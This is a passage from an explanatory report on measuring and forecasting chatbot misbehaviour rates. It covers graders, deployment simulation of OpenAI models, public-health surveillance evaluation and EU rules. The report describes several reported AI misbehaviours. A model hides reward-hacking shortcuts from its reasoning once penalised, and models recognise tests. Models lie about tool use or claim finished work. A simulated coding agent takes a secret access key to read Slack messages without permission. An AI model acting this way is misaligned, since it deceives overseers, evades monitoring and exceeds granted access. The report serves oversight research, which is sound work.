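A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a huge improvement while the model was probably taking more shortcuts. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number taken silently would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to about 46.

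In a comparable run without the reasoning in view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a bigger model, but the direction is what one would expect, because a model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning either by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it, and not mentioning it lets the model keep the reward.

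### Should a developer train on its own measurements?

Training against a grader removes harm that the grader detects, so the harm it misses makes up a growing share of what is left. On the imaginary service, the grader catches 8,000 of the 10,000 weekly cases of harmful advice. Suppose that after training, 90% of those 8,000 cases no longer occur in a form the grader catches. The table compares what happens if all 7,200 disappear with what happens if half of them become harmful advice that the grader misses.

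| | Before training | Cases disappear | Half become unrecognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the grader catches | 8,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Cases the grader misses | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,600 |
| True rate | 0.100% | 0.028% | 0.064% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 29% | 13% |
| Rate corrected with the old sensitivity | 0.100% | 0.010% | 0.010% |

The developer reports a 90% reduction either way, while the true reduction is 72% or 36%. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't fix this because it relies on the grader's old sensitivity, which no longer holds after training. An anchor set wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the grader hasn't changed and would grade the old conversations exactly as before.

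This is the reason to keep a measurement out of training. But the table also shows the benefit of training on it, which is 7,200 fewer harmful conversations a week in one case and 3,600 fewer in the other. The conversations that a grader flags in real use are some of the best evidence of what a chatbot gets wrong, and as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A developer that found thousands of cases of harmful advice would be wrong to refuse to train on them just to keep its statistics accurate.

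The developer can train against the automated grader and still estimate the rate if it also pays experts to label fresh random samples that never enter training. In their work on untreated patients, Feng and colleagues similarly require that the data for updating a model be kept apart from the data for monitoring it. A second automated grader is cheaper than experts, but it protects the measurement only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Two graders built on similar language models may well miss the same things.

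Using a measurement to choose between models is a weaker form of training on it. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a chatbot that all have a true rate of 0.10%, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.009 percentage points, about what 10,000 well-placed expert labels would give. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 0.086%, purely by luck. The developer should use one sample to choose a version and another to estimate the rate it reports.

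Written reasoning is harder to replace than a grader of answers. If training spoils a grader, experts can still read the answers and judge whether the advice was bad, but they can't find a model's shortcuts in its reasoning once training has taught it to leave them out. Google presents the Gemini run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A developer can still penalise a shortcut that it finds in the finished work, such as code written only to pass the tests. This also gives the model some reason to hide what it is doing, but the developer can still check the reasoning separately.

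## Can misbehaviour rates be forecast before a release and checked afterwards?

OpenAI learned that its April 2025 update was sycophantic only after people started using it. *Deployment simulation*, which Williams and colleagues tested on ChatGPT, is a way to find such problems earlier. The developer replays recent real conversations with the unreleased model, measures how often the new replies go wrong, and uses that rate as a forecast. After the release, the developer measures the rate in real use and compares it with the forecast.

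### How the simulation works

Suppose the developer of the imaginary service wants to replace model Y with model X.

1. It draws user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. X writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. The developer adds any important new kinds to its list and freezes the grading instructions for every category. A grader labels the new replies, and the flagged share in each category is the forecast.
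5. After releasing X, the developer runs the same graders on X's real replies.

If the draw picks a user's third question, X receives the first two questions and Y's answers, then answers the third.

Because the graders stay frozen, new grading instructions can't cause a gap between forecast and outcome. But both figures can still be wrong. If a grader misses half of all cases of misbehaviour, the forecast and the outcome may agree perfectly even though both will be half the true rate.

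### Forecasting GPT-5.4

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. Eleven of their 20 categories were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or praise for extremists. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished work. GPT-5 graded the replies.

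For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers made their forecasts in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they filed forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and filed new ones on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so they couldn't have adjusted the forecasts to fit them. However, only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release the model, and those didn't clearly beat either of the two simpler methods used for comparison.

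One of these methods was OpenAI's existing set of hard prompts, real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other was the *previous-rate baseline*, which assumes each kind of misbehaviour will stay as common as it was with the last model.

The simulation was good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. The table shows how often each method got the direction right for the nine kinds of disallowed content that the hard prompts cover, across three model changes.

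| Changes counted | Simulation | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| The same, without extremism | 9 of 10 (90%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| All changes | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

Including extremism exaggerates the gap between the simulation and the hard prompts. Every model passed all the hard prompts on extremism, so that test predicted no change and was counted as wrong all three times. Extremism was also very rare, at 0.1 to 4.6 cases per 100,000 replies, so its measured changes depend on few cases. With extremism excluded, the simulation was still right more often, 9 times out of 10 against 7, but that is weak evidence of a difference.

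Across 60 pairs of category and model, forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. But some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that roughly identifies the common ones will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates, and both methods had a median error of about 1.5-fold.

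### Losing to the previous rate

The simulation didn't beat the previous-rate baseline, although the researchers had predicted it would. The table shows some of the simulation's successes and failures, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
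| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate what its tools had done about three times as often as GPT-5.2, an increase that nobody could have predicted from GPT-5.2's rate alone. The simulation's worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. It predicted that the rate would fall to a sixth of its previous level, but the rate tripled.

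To compare the methods, the researchers gave each forecast a penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = -\bigl[\,r \ln p + (1-r)\ln(1-p)\,\bigr]$$

Here *p* is the forecast rate and *r* is the measured rate, and the penalty is lowest when they are equal. The simulation had a lower penalty than the previous-rate baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well 66% of the time (a p-value of 0.66), so the result is not evidence that the simulation was better.

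Averaging the penalties gives most weight to common misbehaviour. The simulation was closer than the baseline on extremism and further off on fabricated facts, but the fabricated facts error raised its average penalty about 70 times as much as the extremism improvement lowered it. The simulation did worse overall because of fabricated facts and calculator hacking, though its better result on lying about tools kept the gap small.

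A typing error also affected the result. The researchers had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the baseline look worse than it was. Before they corrected this, the simulation was ahead on average, though not significantly (p = 0.20). Correcting a separate mistake in the hard-prompt forecasts also weakened the evidence for the simulation's lead on those prompts, from p = 0.006 to p = 0.047. The researchers report both corrections and say that the hard-prompt result no longer counts as confirmation, because they made the change after seeing the outcomes.

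Among categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation forecast the new rate better than the previous rate did in 8 of 11. Among the others, it did so in only 3 of 9. The researchers reasonably emphasise the larger changes because those matter most when deciding whether to release a model. But nobody knows in advance which rates will change, and assuming no change is bound to do badly on the ones that do. Like the old CDC figures that beat Google Flu Trends, the previous rate is accurate most of the time but can't warn of a change.

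### Two sources of error

A forecast can fail because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. To separate these errors, the researchers ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replayed conversations that people had actually had with GPT-5.4. If *r*(X→Y) is the rate when X replays conversations from Y, and *r*(X) is X's rate in real use, then

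$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{measured rate}} = \underbrace{\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X\to X)}}_{\text{changed conversations}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(X\to X)}{r(X)}}_{\text{simulated environment}}$$

Suppose the imaginary developer forecasts 8 cases per 100,000, the simulation on new conversations gives 10, and the measured rate is 20. The change in conversations lowered the forecast by a fifth, and the unrealistic environment halved it, so the forecast is 40% of the measured rate. When the two errors run in opposite directions, they can cancel out and make a poor simulation look accurate.

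For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the live product, a mismatch OpenAI has since corrected. This is encouraging for the method because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will do. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products, and a model with a major new ability might change people's conversations much more.

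A developer can reduce errors caused by the simulated environment by comparing two simulations. When GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations, its harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000, below the 56.0 measured in real use. GPT-5.4's simulated rate was 36.5, which is 3% lower. Applying that 3% fall to the real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of about 54, much closer to the eventual 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. Martin and colleagues corrected Google's flu estimates in a similar way, by applying the change in Google's figure to the latest official one. This correction works only if the environment distorts both models' rates by about the same factor, and the adjusted forecast was still for a fall in harassment, when the real rate rose.

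The choice of conversations matters too, because the typical rate varied more during one model's deployment than between models, although the largest changes mostly came with a new model. Besides OpenAI's changes to the system prompt, chance may have contributed to the variation within a deployment, because a single week contains few cases of a rare misbehaviour.

If the variation is real, a developer should replay the newest conversations it has. The researchers instead drew conversations from a long period for their forecasts, hoping to even out seasonal effects. Their sample of GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January, almost six weeks before they began measuring GPT-5.4.

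### Can a model recognise a simulation?

Realistic simulated conversations are also harder for a model to identify as tests. GPT-5.2 labelled nearly every conventional benchmark run as a test, but only 5.1% of simulated conversations, almost the same as the 5.4% for real ones. The real conversations it mislabelled mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

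The researchers also looked for *metagaming*, meaning reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. It appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76% of runs on conventional tests, depending on the test. On every measure, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one. However, GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, which is an easy case. A new model might notice that it had not written the earlier replies.

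Coding agents are harder to simulate because they run commands, edit files and contact other computers. An unreleased agent with access to real systems could cause the damage that the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the results of the agent's commands. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

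To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge the real ending of a task and a simulated one, and asked which was real. At first the judge picked the simulated ending as the real one 11.6% of the time. They then gave the tool simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past command results and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judge picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

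Later simulations seem less convincing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the judge chose the simulated ending 42.6% of the time. But OpenAI had replaced the judge, GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the simulation may have been less realistic or the judge may have been better at spotting it.

GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tasks. The rate was 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models, so Astra might also show more awareness than that in real use. Even so, these figures are less reassuring than the ones for chat, though still much lower than those from purpose-built tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such reasoning in 41% to 51% of Astra's test runs, depending on how long the model could reason, and concluded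 that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

### Has OpenAI scored its published forecasts?

OpenAI describes each major model's safety tests in a published *system card*. Several cards in 2026 included simulated misbehaviour rates, but only GPT-5.4's forecasts have a full public score.

| Model | What OpenAI forecast | Published check against real use |
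|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 20 categories in ChatGPT | Full comparison by Williams and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | Disallowed content and dishonesty in ChatGPT; internal coding | None, because the simulation had changed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | For internal coding only, and without figures |
| GPT-6 Astra | Internal coding | None in the card |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the method experimental and acknowledges that some estimates had significant biases. It forecast that 56 in every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would break the harassment policy. OpenAI expected fewer violations in the live product because the forecast did not account for the product's other safeguards.

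Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.6 Sol, 85% below the rate in the earlier card. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the new version of its method, it found no significant difference in harassment between them. Most of the apparent fall must therefore come from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment or which conversations it sampled.

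In the same card, OpenAI explains that it couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because the simulation had changed so much, and promises to make such checks a priority. OpenAI could have kept the old version of the simulation running until it had scored the forecasts, as a developer can run an old grader alongside a new one. The Astra card, published eight weeks later, has no score for GPT-5.6 Sol's ChatGPT forecasts either.

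OpenAI has started to publish a check on the simulation itself. It had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations and compared the results with the model's real misbehaviour rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour. The check measures only errors from the simulated environment, so it can't measure how much people's conversations will change after a release.

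In the card, OpenAI forecast two statistically significant changes in disallowed content. Sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a 10% significance threshold and didn't correct for the number of categories it tested. About one in ten categories with no real change would therefore appear to have changed, so at least one of these two results could easily be due to chance.

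For internal coding, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would do seriously objectionable things more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored real use by its staff. This is the best sign so far that the method works for agents, but outsiders can't judge how close the match was without the figures.

A scored forecast would be especially useful when other tests disagree with live traffic. In August 2026, OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5.6 Sol in deliberately difficult conversations with simulated users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that update, 90.1% of the updated model's replies about self-harm met OpenAI's policy, compared with 96.7% for the previous ChatGPT model. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses in its experiments with real users, and said it would investigate the difference. The card has no section on deployment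 simulation.

### GPT-6 Astra's simulated rates

For the Astra card, OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol replay the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor rated misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 means the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
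|---|---|---|
| Flags at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Flags at level 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Flags at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |

The 53% drop in serious flags is too large to be chance, though with so few cases the true drop could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The drop also does not seem to come from tasks that the models recognised as tests. Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI left out every task that either model's reasoning showed it had recognised as a test. This check would miss tasks that a model recognised as tests without saying so in its reasoning.

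Despite improvements elsewhere, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. In one simulated task, a user asked Astra to find out why people were getting duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, without asking for permission.

OpenAI presents these rates as evidence about its own internal use, where the work differs from what its customers do. They are useful for comparing the two models on OpenAI's tasks, but they don't show how often Astra will misbehave when the public uses it.

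### Testing with public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated their test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that McBain and colleagues searched for discussions of mental health. WildChat's users had free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to let researchers publish their chats.

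Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%, so a regulator or customer using them to choose between two models would still be misled more than a third of the time.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full written reasoning either. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though this difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran a similar analysis with two more models. Hiding the reasoning increased the error most when the grader had to recognise concealed uncertainty. That error roughly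 tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

WildChat was far less accurate for misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks. Errors in six such categories, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work, were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat contains few conversations of this kind. Two thirds of the WildChat conversations that Sheahan and Carroll sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. Even so, WildChat revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about its real rate, although the behaviour didn't exist when people had those conversations.

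Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer the same 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated test for serious misalignment. For those models, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The researchers caution that both tests may mostly measure common faults such as weak refusals and invented facts, so the match doesn't necessarily mean that ordinary chats reveal the most dangerous tendencies. They also warn that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 could have the same bias.

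### What a replay leaves out

The simulation ends after one reply, so it doesn't show how users would react. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. But some harms build up slowly, such as a person's growing dependence on a flattering chatbot. If the new model is more flattering than the old one, people may confide in it more after a few weeks, and conversations with the old model won't include those disclosures.

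Checking the forecast after release can't reveal problems in traffic that the researchers excluded from both measurements. The forecast could match the outcome perfectly even if the model behaved much worse in excluded traffic, such as Temporary Chats.

Simulations can also miss rare events. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10% chance of containing one. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about ten such failures daily. Replaying more of the conversations most likely to go wrong, and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling, would help with known dangers.

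The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had little testing. It would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but the researchers showed this only afterwards, and that behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, they found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations. They concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, but this assumes that the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times, which nobody has verified.

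Old conversations also can't show how people will use a feature that doesn't exist yet. If the developer lets the imaginary chatbot send emails, last month's conversations will contain few requests to send one. The developer could ask testers to use the feature, but their requests would probably differ from the public's.

Many of the graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to tell deception from an honest mistake. This makes Astra's lower rates harder to interpret, because OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. Suppose the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's. Sol's 73 flags would then represent about 91 cases and Astra's 34 about 85, so the two models would seriously misbehave almost equally often. Such a large drop in detection is unlikely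 for openly destructive acts, which a monitor can usually recognise from the agent's actions alone, but more plausible for subtle misbehaviour, such as deliberately poor work.

Comparing a forecast with real use can't show whether a model has learned to evade detection, because the same monitor would miss the same cases in both. When the independent evaluator METR (2026) assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it wrote that if later models showed far less misbehaviour, it might become more concerned about catastrophic misalignment, because the models might have learned to evade detection. METR argued that ruling this out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which traditional testing before release doesn't provide.

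## How is a monitoring system itself checked, and by whom?

METR's case for deep access applies to a developer's measurements as well as its models. Someone who sees only a published rate can't tell how many cases the grader missed or how many of its flags were false. Public health agencies have the same problem with disease counts, so they periodically evaluate the whole surveillance system, including the case definitions, the people who report and how long reports take to arrive.

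### Nine attributes

In *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* (2001), German, Lee and colleagues describe the CDC's widely used method, which starts with the system's purpose and how people have used its data. In 1983, for example, health workers in Kentucky sought out reports of hepatitis A instead of waiting for them. They spent $4,299 on staff and telephone calls and found nine extra cases. By treating those patients' contacts, they prevented an estimated seven more, at about $614 per case prevented. A chatbot developer could similarly ask what it changed because of its weekly rate, and how much harm those changes prevented.

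Evaluators then examine nine attributes. *Evaluation of Two Influenza Surveillance Systems in South Africa* (Budgell, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) applied all nine to two programmes. In the first, Viral Watch, volunteer doctors and clinics take swabs from outpatients with flu-like illness. In the second, paid staff enrol patients admitted to hospital with severe respiratory infections.

| Attribute | What it covers | Viral Watch | Hospital programme |
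|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | How easy the system is to run | Short forms; about $100,000 a year for tests and $20,000 for coordination | Trained staff; $500,000 to $800,000 a year |
| Flexibility | How well it adapts to new needs | Grew from under 20 sites to 205 | Added tuberculosis patients at some sites |
| Data quality | Whether records are complete and correct | 62% of forms complete | 40 of 43 key items over 90% complete |
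| Acceptability | Whether people are willing to take part | 21% of sites sent fewer than five samples in 2011 | 98% of patients had all their forms sent in |
| Sensitivity | Share of true cases found | 90% | 90% to 94% in children under five |
| Predictive value positive (the CDC's name for positive predictive value) | Share of reported cases that are real | 48% | 13% to 16% in children under five |
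| Representativeness | Whether the data reflect the whole population | All nine provinces | Six hospitals in four provinces |
| Timeliness | Speed of each step | 98% of swabs within a week of first symptoms | 93% of swabs within a week of first symptoms |
| Stability | Whether it keeps running without failures | Many sites, few resources | Dedicated staff, but reliant on foreign funding |

Each programme did some things better than the other. Viral Watch detected the start of the flu season about two weeks earlier and cost much less. But its volunteers sent few samples outside the season, so it couldn't establish a normal level of flu or show clearly when a season had ended. The hospital programme could show who became severely ill, though it had no hospitals in the three Cape provinces. Budgell and colleagues recommended keeping both programmes and extending the hospital one to more of the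 country, even if that meant collecting less information.

They also found that doctors didn't closely follow a new case definition that Viral Watch adopted in March 2012. The new definition was slightly better at picking out flu, but the share of enrolled patients who met the definition in use fell from 82% to 65% after the change. A developer's own experts could easily do the same with rewritten labelling instructions, so the developer should check a sample of labels against the instructions before trusting the new figures.

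The sensitivity figures in the table are probably too high. To calculate them, the researchers compared enrolled patients who met the definition with patients whom staff had enrolled by mistake. The calculation leaves out people with flu whom nobody enrolled. Suppose 100 people with flu visit a clinic, the doctor enrols 50 of them, and 45 of those meet the definition. The calculation gives a sensitivity of 90%, although the programme found at most half the cases. A developer would make the same mistake by testing its grader only on conversations already flagged as suspicious.

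Several of the researchers worked for the institute that runs both programmes, or for the CDC, which partly funds one of them. They were open about the weaknesses of both, but their ties show why it matters who does the checking. There is little guidance on this. Calba, Goutard and colleagues (2015), in *Surveillance systems evaluation*, reviewed 15 published approaches and found that only three came with practical tools such as questionnaires or scoring sheets. Many didn't specify who should carry out the evaluation. One left it to the health ministry, while another called for a team of three or four, including a laboratory expert and an epidemiologist.

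### Scoring the imaginary service

An evaluator of the imaginary chatbot service would soon find that improving one attribute makes another worse.

| Attribute | Current result | Possible improvement | Cost of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The grader flags 80% of cases | Also flag the 200,000 highest-scoring conversations now left unflagged | Positive predictive value falls from 44% to 4% |
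| Timeliness | Experts' figure arrives after four weeks | Publish after one week | Fewer labels, so a wider margin of error |
| Representativeness | The grader flags 90% of cases in English and 60% in other languages | Move expert labels to other languages | A less precise rate for English |
| Acceptability | Some users avoid monitored chats | Exempt private chats from monitoring | Nobody measures the exempted chats |

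The first row shows the sharpest conflict. Flagging those 200,000 conversations would catch another 1,600 cases and raise sensitivity to 96%, but it would also increase the number of flags from 17,990 to 217,990. If staff can review 1,000 randomly chosen flags a week and contact the users concerned, they now find about 445 people who got harmful advice, but would find only about 44 after the change. A team that wants to help users should therefore keep the stricter cut-off, while a team estimating prevalence can use stratified sampling instead. Because of such conflicts, German and colleagues advise evaluators to decide which attributes matter most for a system's purpose before recommending changes.

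The problem in the last row can distort the rate itself. Suppose the developer doesn't sample private chats, which make up 10% of conversations, and 0.30% of them contain harmful advice. If the overall rate is 0.10%, the rate in the other conversations is about 0.078%, and the developer will publish that lower figure. Monitoring private chats would remove the gap, but might drive the people who use them to another service.

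German and colleagues point out that a system that misses many cases can still show trends if its sensitivity, the share of cases it catches, stays about the same. Suppose a grader makes no false flags and catches 40% of cases. If cases fall from 10,000 to 5,000, flags fall from 4,000 to 2,000, which correctly shows that cases halved. But if the developer raises the grader's sensitivity to 80% in the same month, the number of flags stays at 4,000 even though cases halved.

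For rare harms, specificity has to stay constant too. Specificity isn't one of the nine attributes, but positive predictive value depends on it. When the imaginary grader's specificity slips from 99.9% to 99.8%, its positive predictive value drops from 44% to 29%, so an evaluator who checked positive predictive value regularly would notice. A grader whose standards gradually changed could still score well on "stability" if it ran every day without a fault, because German and colleagues use the word for outages, repairs and staff shortages. An evaluator of an AI system should therefore also ask for the results of an anchor set.

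### What practitioners told NIST

Deployed AI has no accepted equivalent of the CDC's method. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 200 participants from government, companies, universities and civil society, and reviewed 87 papers. Participants complained that they had no standards for judging their monitoring, and that it was often unclear what to monitor.

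Participants asked how to tell when drift has made a model stale. Some wanted agreed baselines and thresholds at which a deviation would trigger a review. One also asked how to monitor drift when developers act quickly on what they find, which is the same problem as with the counsellors' calls.

Participants also lacked good reference labels, or sets of correct answers, and the literature describes labels from real use as late, expensive or missing. Asking users doesn't solve this because, as one participant pointed out, most people ignore pop-up surveys and those who answer tend to be unhappy.

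Participants also thought the field pays too little attention to feedback between people and AI, including how users change their behaviour as they get used to a system. Human-AI interaction made up a larger share of the workshop notes than of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that the literature may neglect the subject, though the difference may also reflect who came to the workshops and how the team chose the papers.

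The review catalogues problems that practitioners and researchers raised, but it doesn't measure how common each problem is or test any remedy. It includes no papers released after June 2025, so it doesn't cover OpenAI's mental-health estimates or the tests of deployment simulation. One paper in the review recommended comparing pre-release evaluations with results after release, which Williams and colleagues have since done in detail.

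Other complaints probably still hold. One participant asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. Another noted that outside evaluations are often done only once, so they can't detect a grader that changes six months later.

### What the law requires

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime, and to use the data to check that each system still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risk. The high-risk category covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and uses listed in the Act such as hiring and credit scoring. It usually excludes general chatbots.

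It is unclear whether this duty has started. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July, postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. But it postponed only parts of the Act's Chapter III, and the monitoring duty is in Chapter IX, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, therefore lists the duty as applying to AI in many regulated products since 2 August 2026.

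On that reading, providers already have to monitor compliance with requirements that don't yet apply. The rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are also postponed, so regulators would probably struggle to enforce the duty before the later dates. Even then, most systems already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

The amendment also makes monitoring plans less uniform. The Commission was originally going to set a binding template, but it now has to publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027. The stated reason is to let providers design monitoring that suits their organisation, which is sensible given how much AI systems differ. But two companies may define and count the same harm so differently that their figures can't be compared.

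Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which calls for independent outside evaluations. A company can skip these if it shows that its model is as safe as one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that monitoring after release has to feed back into the company's risk analysis. But the risks that the Code singles out are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, so a company could follow it without ever estimating how often its chatbot gives bad medical advice.

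Under the amendment, the EU's AI Office alone supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, which would include ChatGPT and Claude. The Office can demand information, inspect premises and fine a company that gives misleading answers. It could ask how a developer arrived at a published rate, but nothing requires it to do so regularly.

In the United States, makers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries linked to their products. The FDA can also order follow-up studies of some higher-risk devices, and makers of AI devices can get advance approval for planned updates if they describe how they will test the changes. These rules haven't made routine monitoring common. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found plans for surveillance after deployment in only 9% of AI healthcare tools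 registered with the FDA. A general chatbot usually isn't a medical device, even when people ask it about their medicines.

None of these rules requires a chatbot developer to publish its grader's error rates, keep earlier versions of a harm rate or report revisions to it. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to declare how accurate their product is, but that is different from the accuracy of the monitoring. The closest existing rule is in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms and search engines to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated content moderation. The largest must do so for each official EU language. Lawmakers could extend this requirement to AI developers' published safety rates without creating a new kind of obligation.

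### Protecting the people who publish bad news

Publishing revisions takes some courage even where it is routine. On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and accused her without evidence of manipulating the numbers. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the post in his first term, condemned the firing and explained that the commissioner sees the figures only after career staff have finished them.

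In September, the agency published its large preliminary downward revision for March 2025 on schedule. That is good evidence that its staff could still work independently in the weeks after the dismissal. It can't rule out a slower effect, in which future commissioners avoid improving methods because doing so might produce embarrassing revisions.

US law gives the commissioner a four-year term but allows the president to end it early. The European Statistics Code of Practice, which applies to statistical offices in the EU, offers stronger formal protection. It calls for laws that specify the grounds for dismissing a chief statistician, and those grounds must not compromise professional independence. Under the code, chief statisticians alone decide on methods and the timing of releases. Offices must also measure and document their errors and regularly analyse their revisions. Britain also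 has a separate regulator, which cancelled the Labour Force Survey's accreditation.

A developer could give its measurement team much of the independence of a statistical office. The team could choose its methods, publish on fixed dates and report to the board instead of to the managers whose product it measures. Executives could see a figure shortly before publication, but not delay or change it. The team would still be less independent than a statistical office, because the company would pay its members and could dismiss them. The company would also need someone from outside to check the team's work.

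### What an audit can miss

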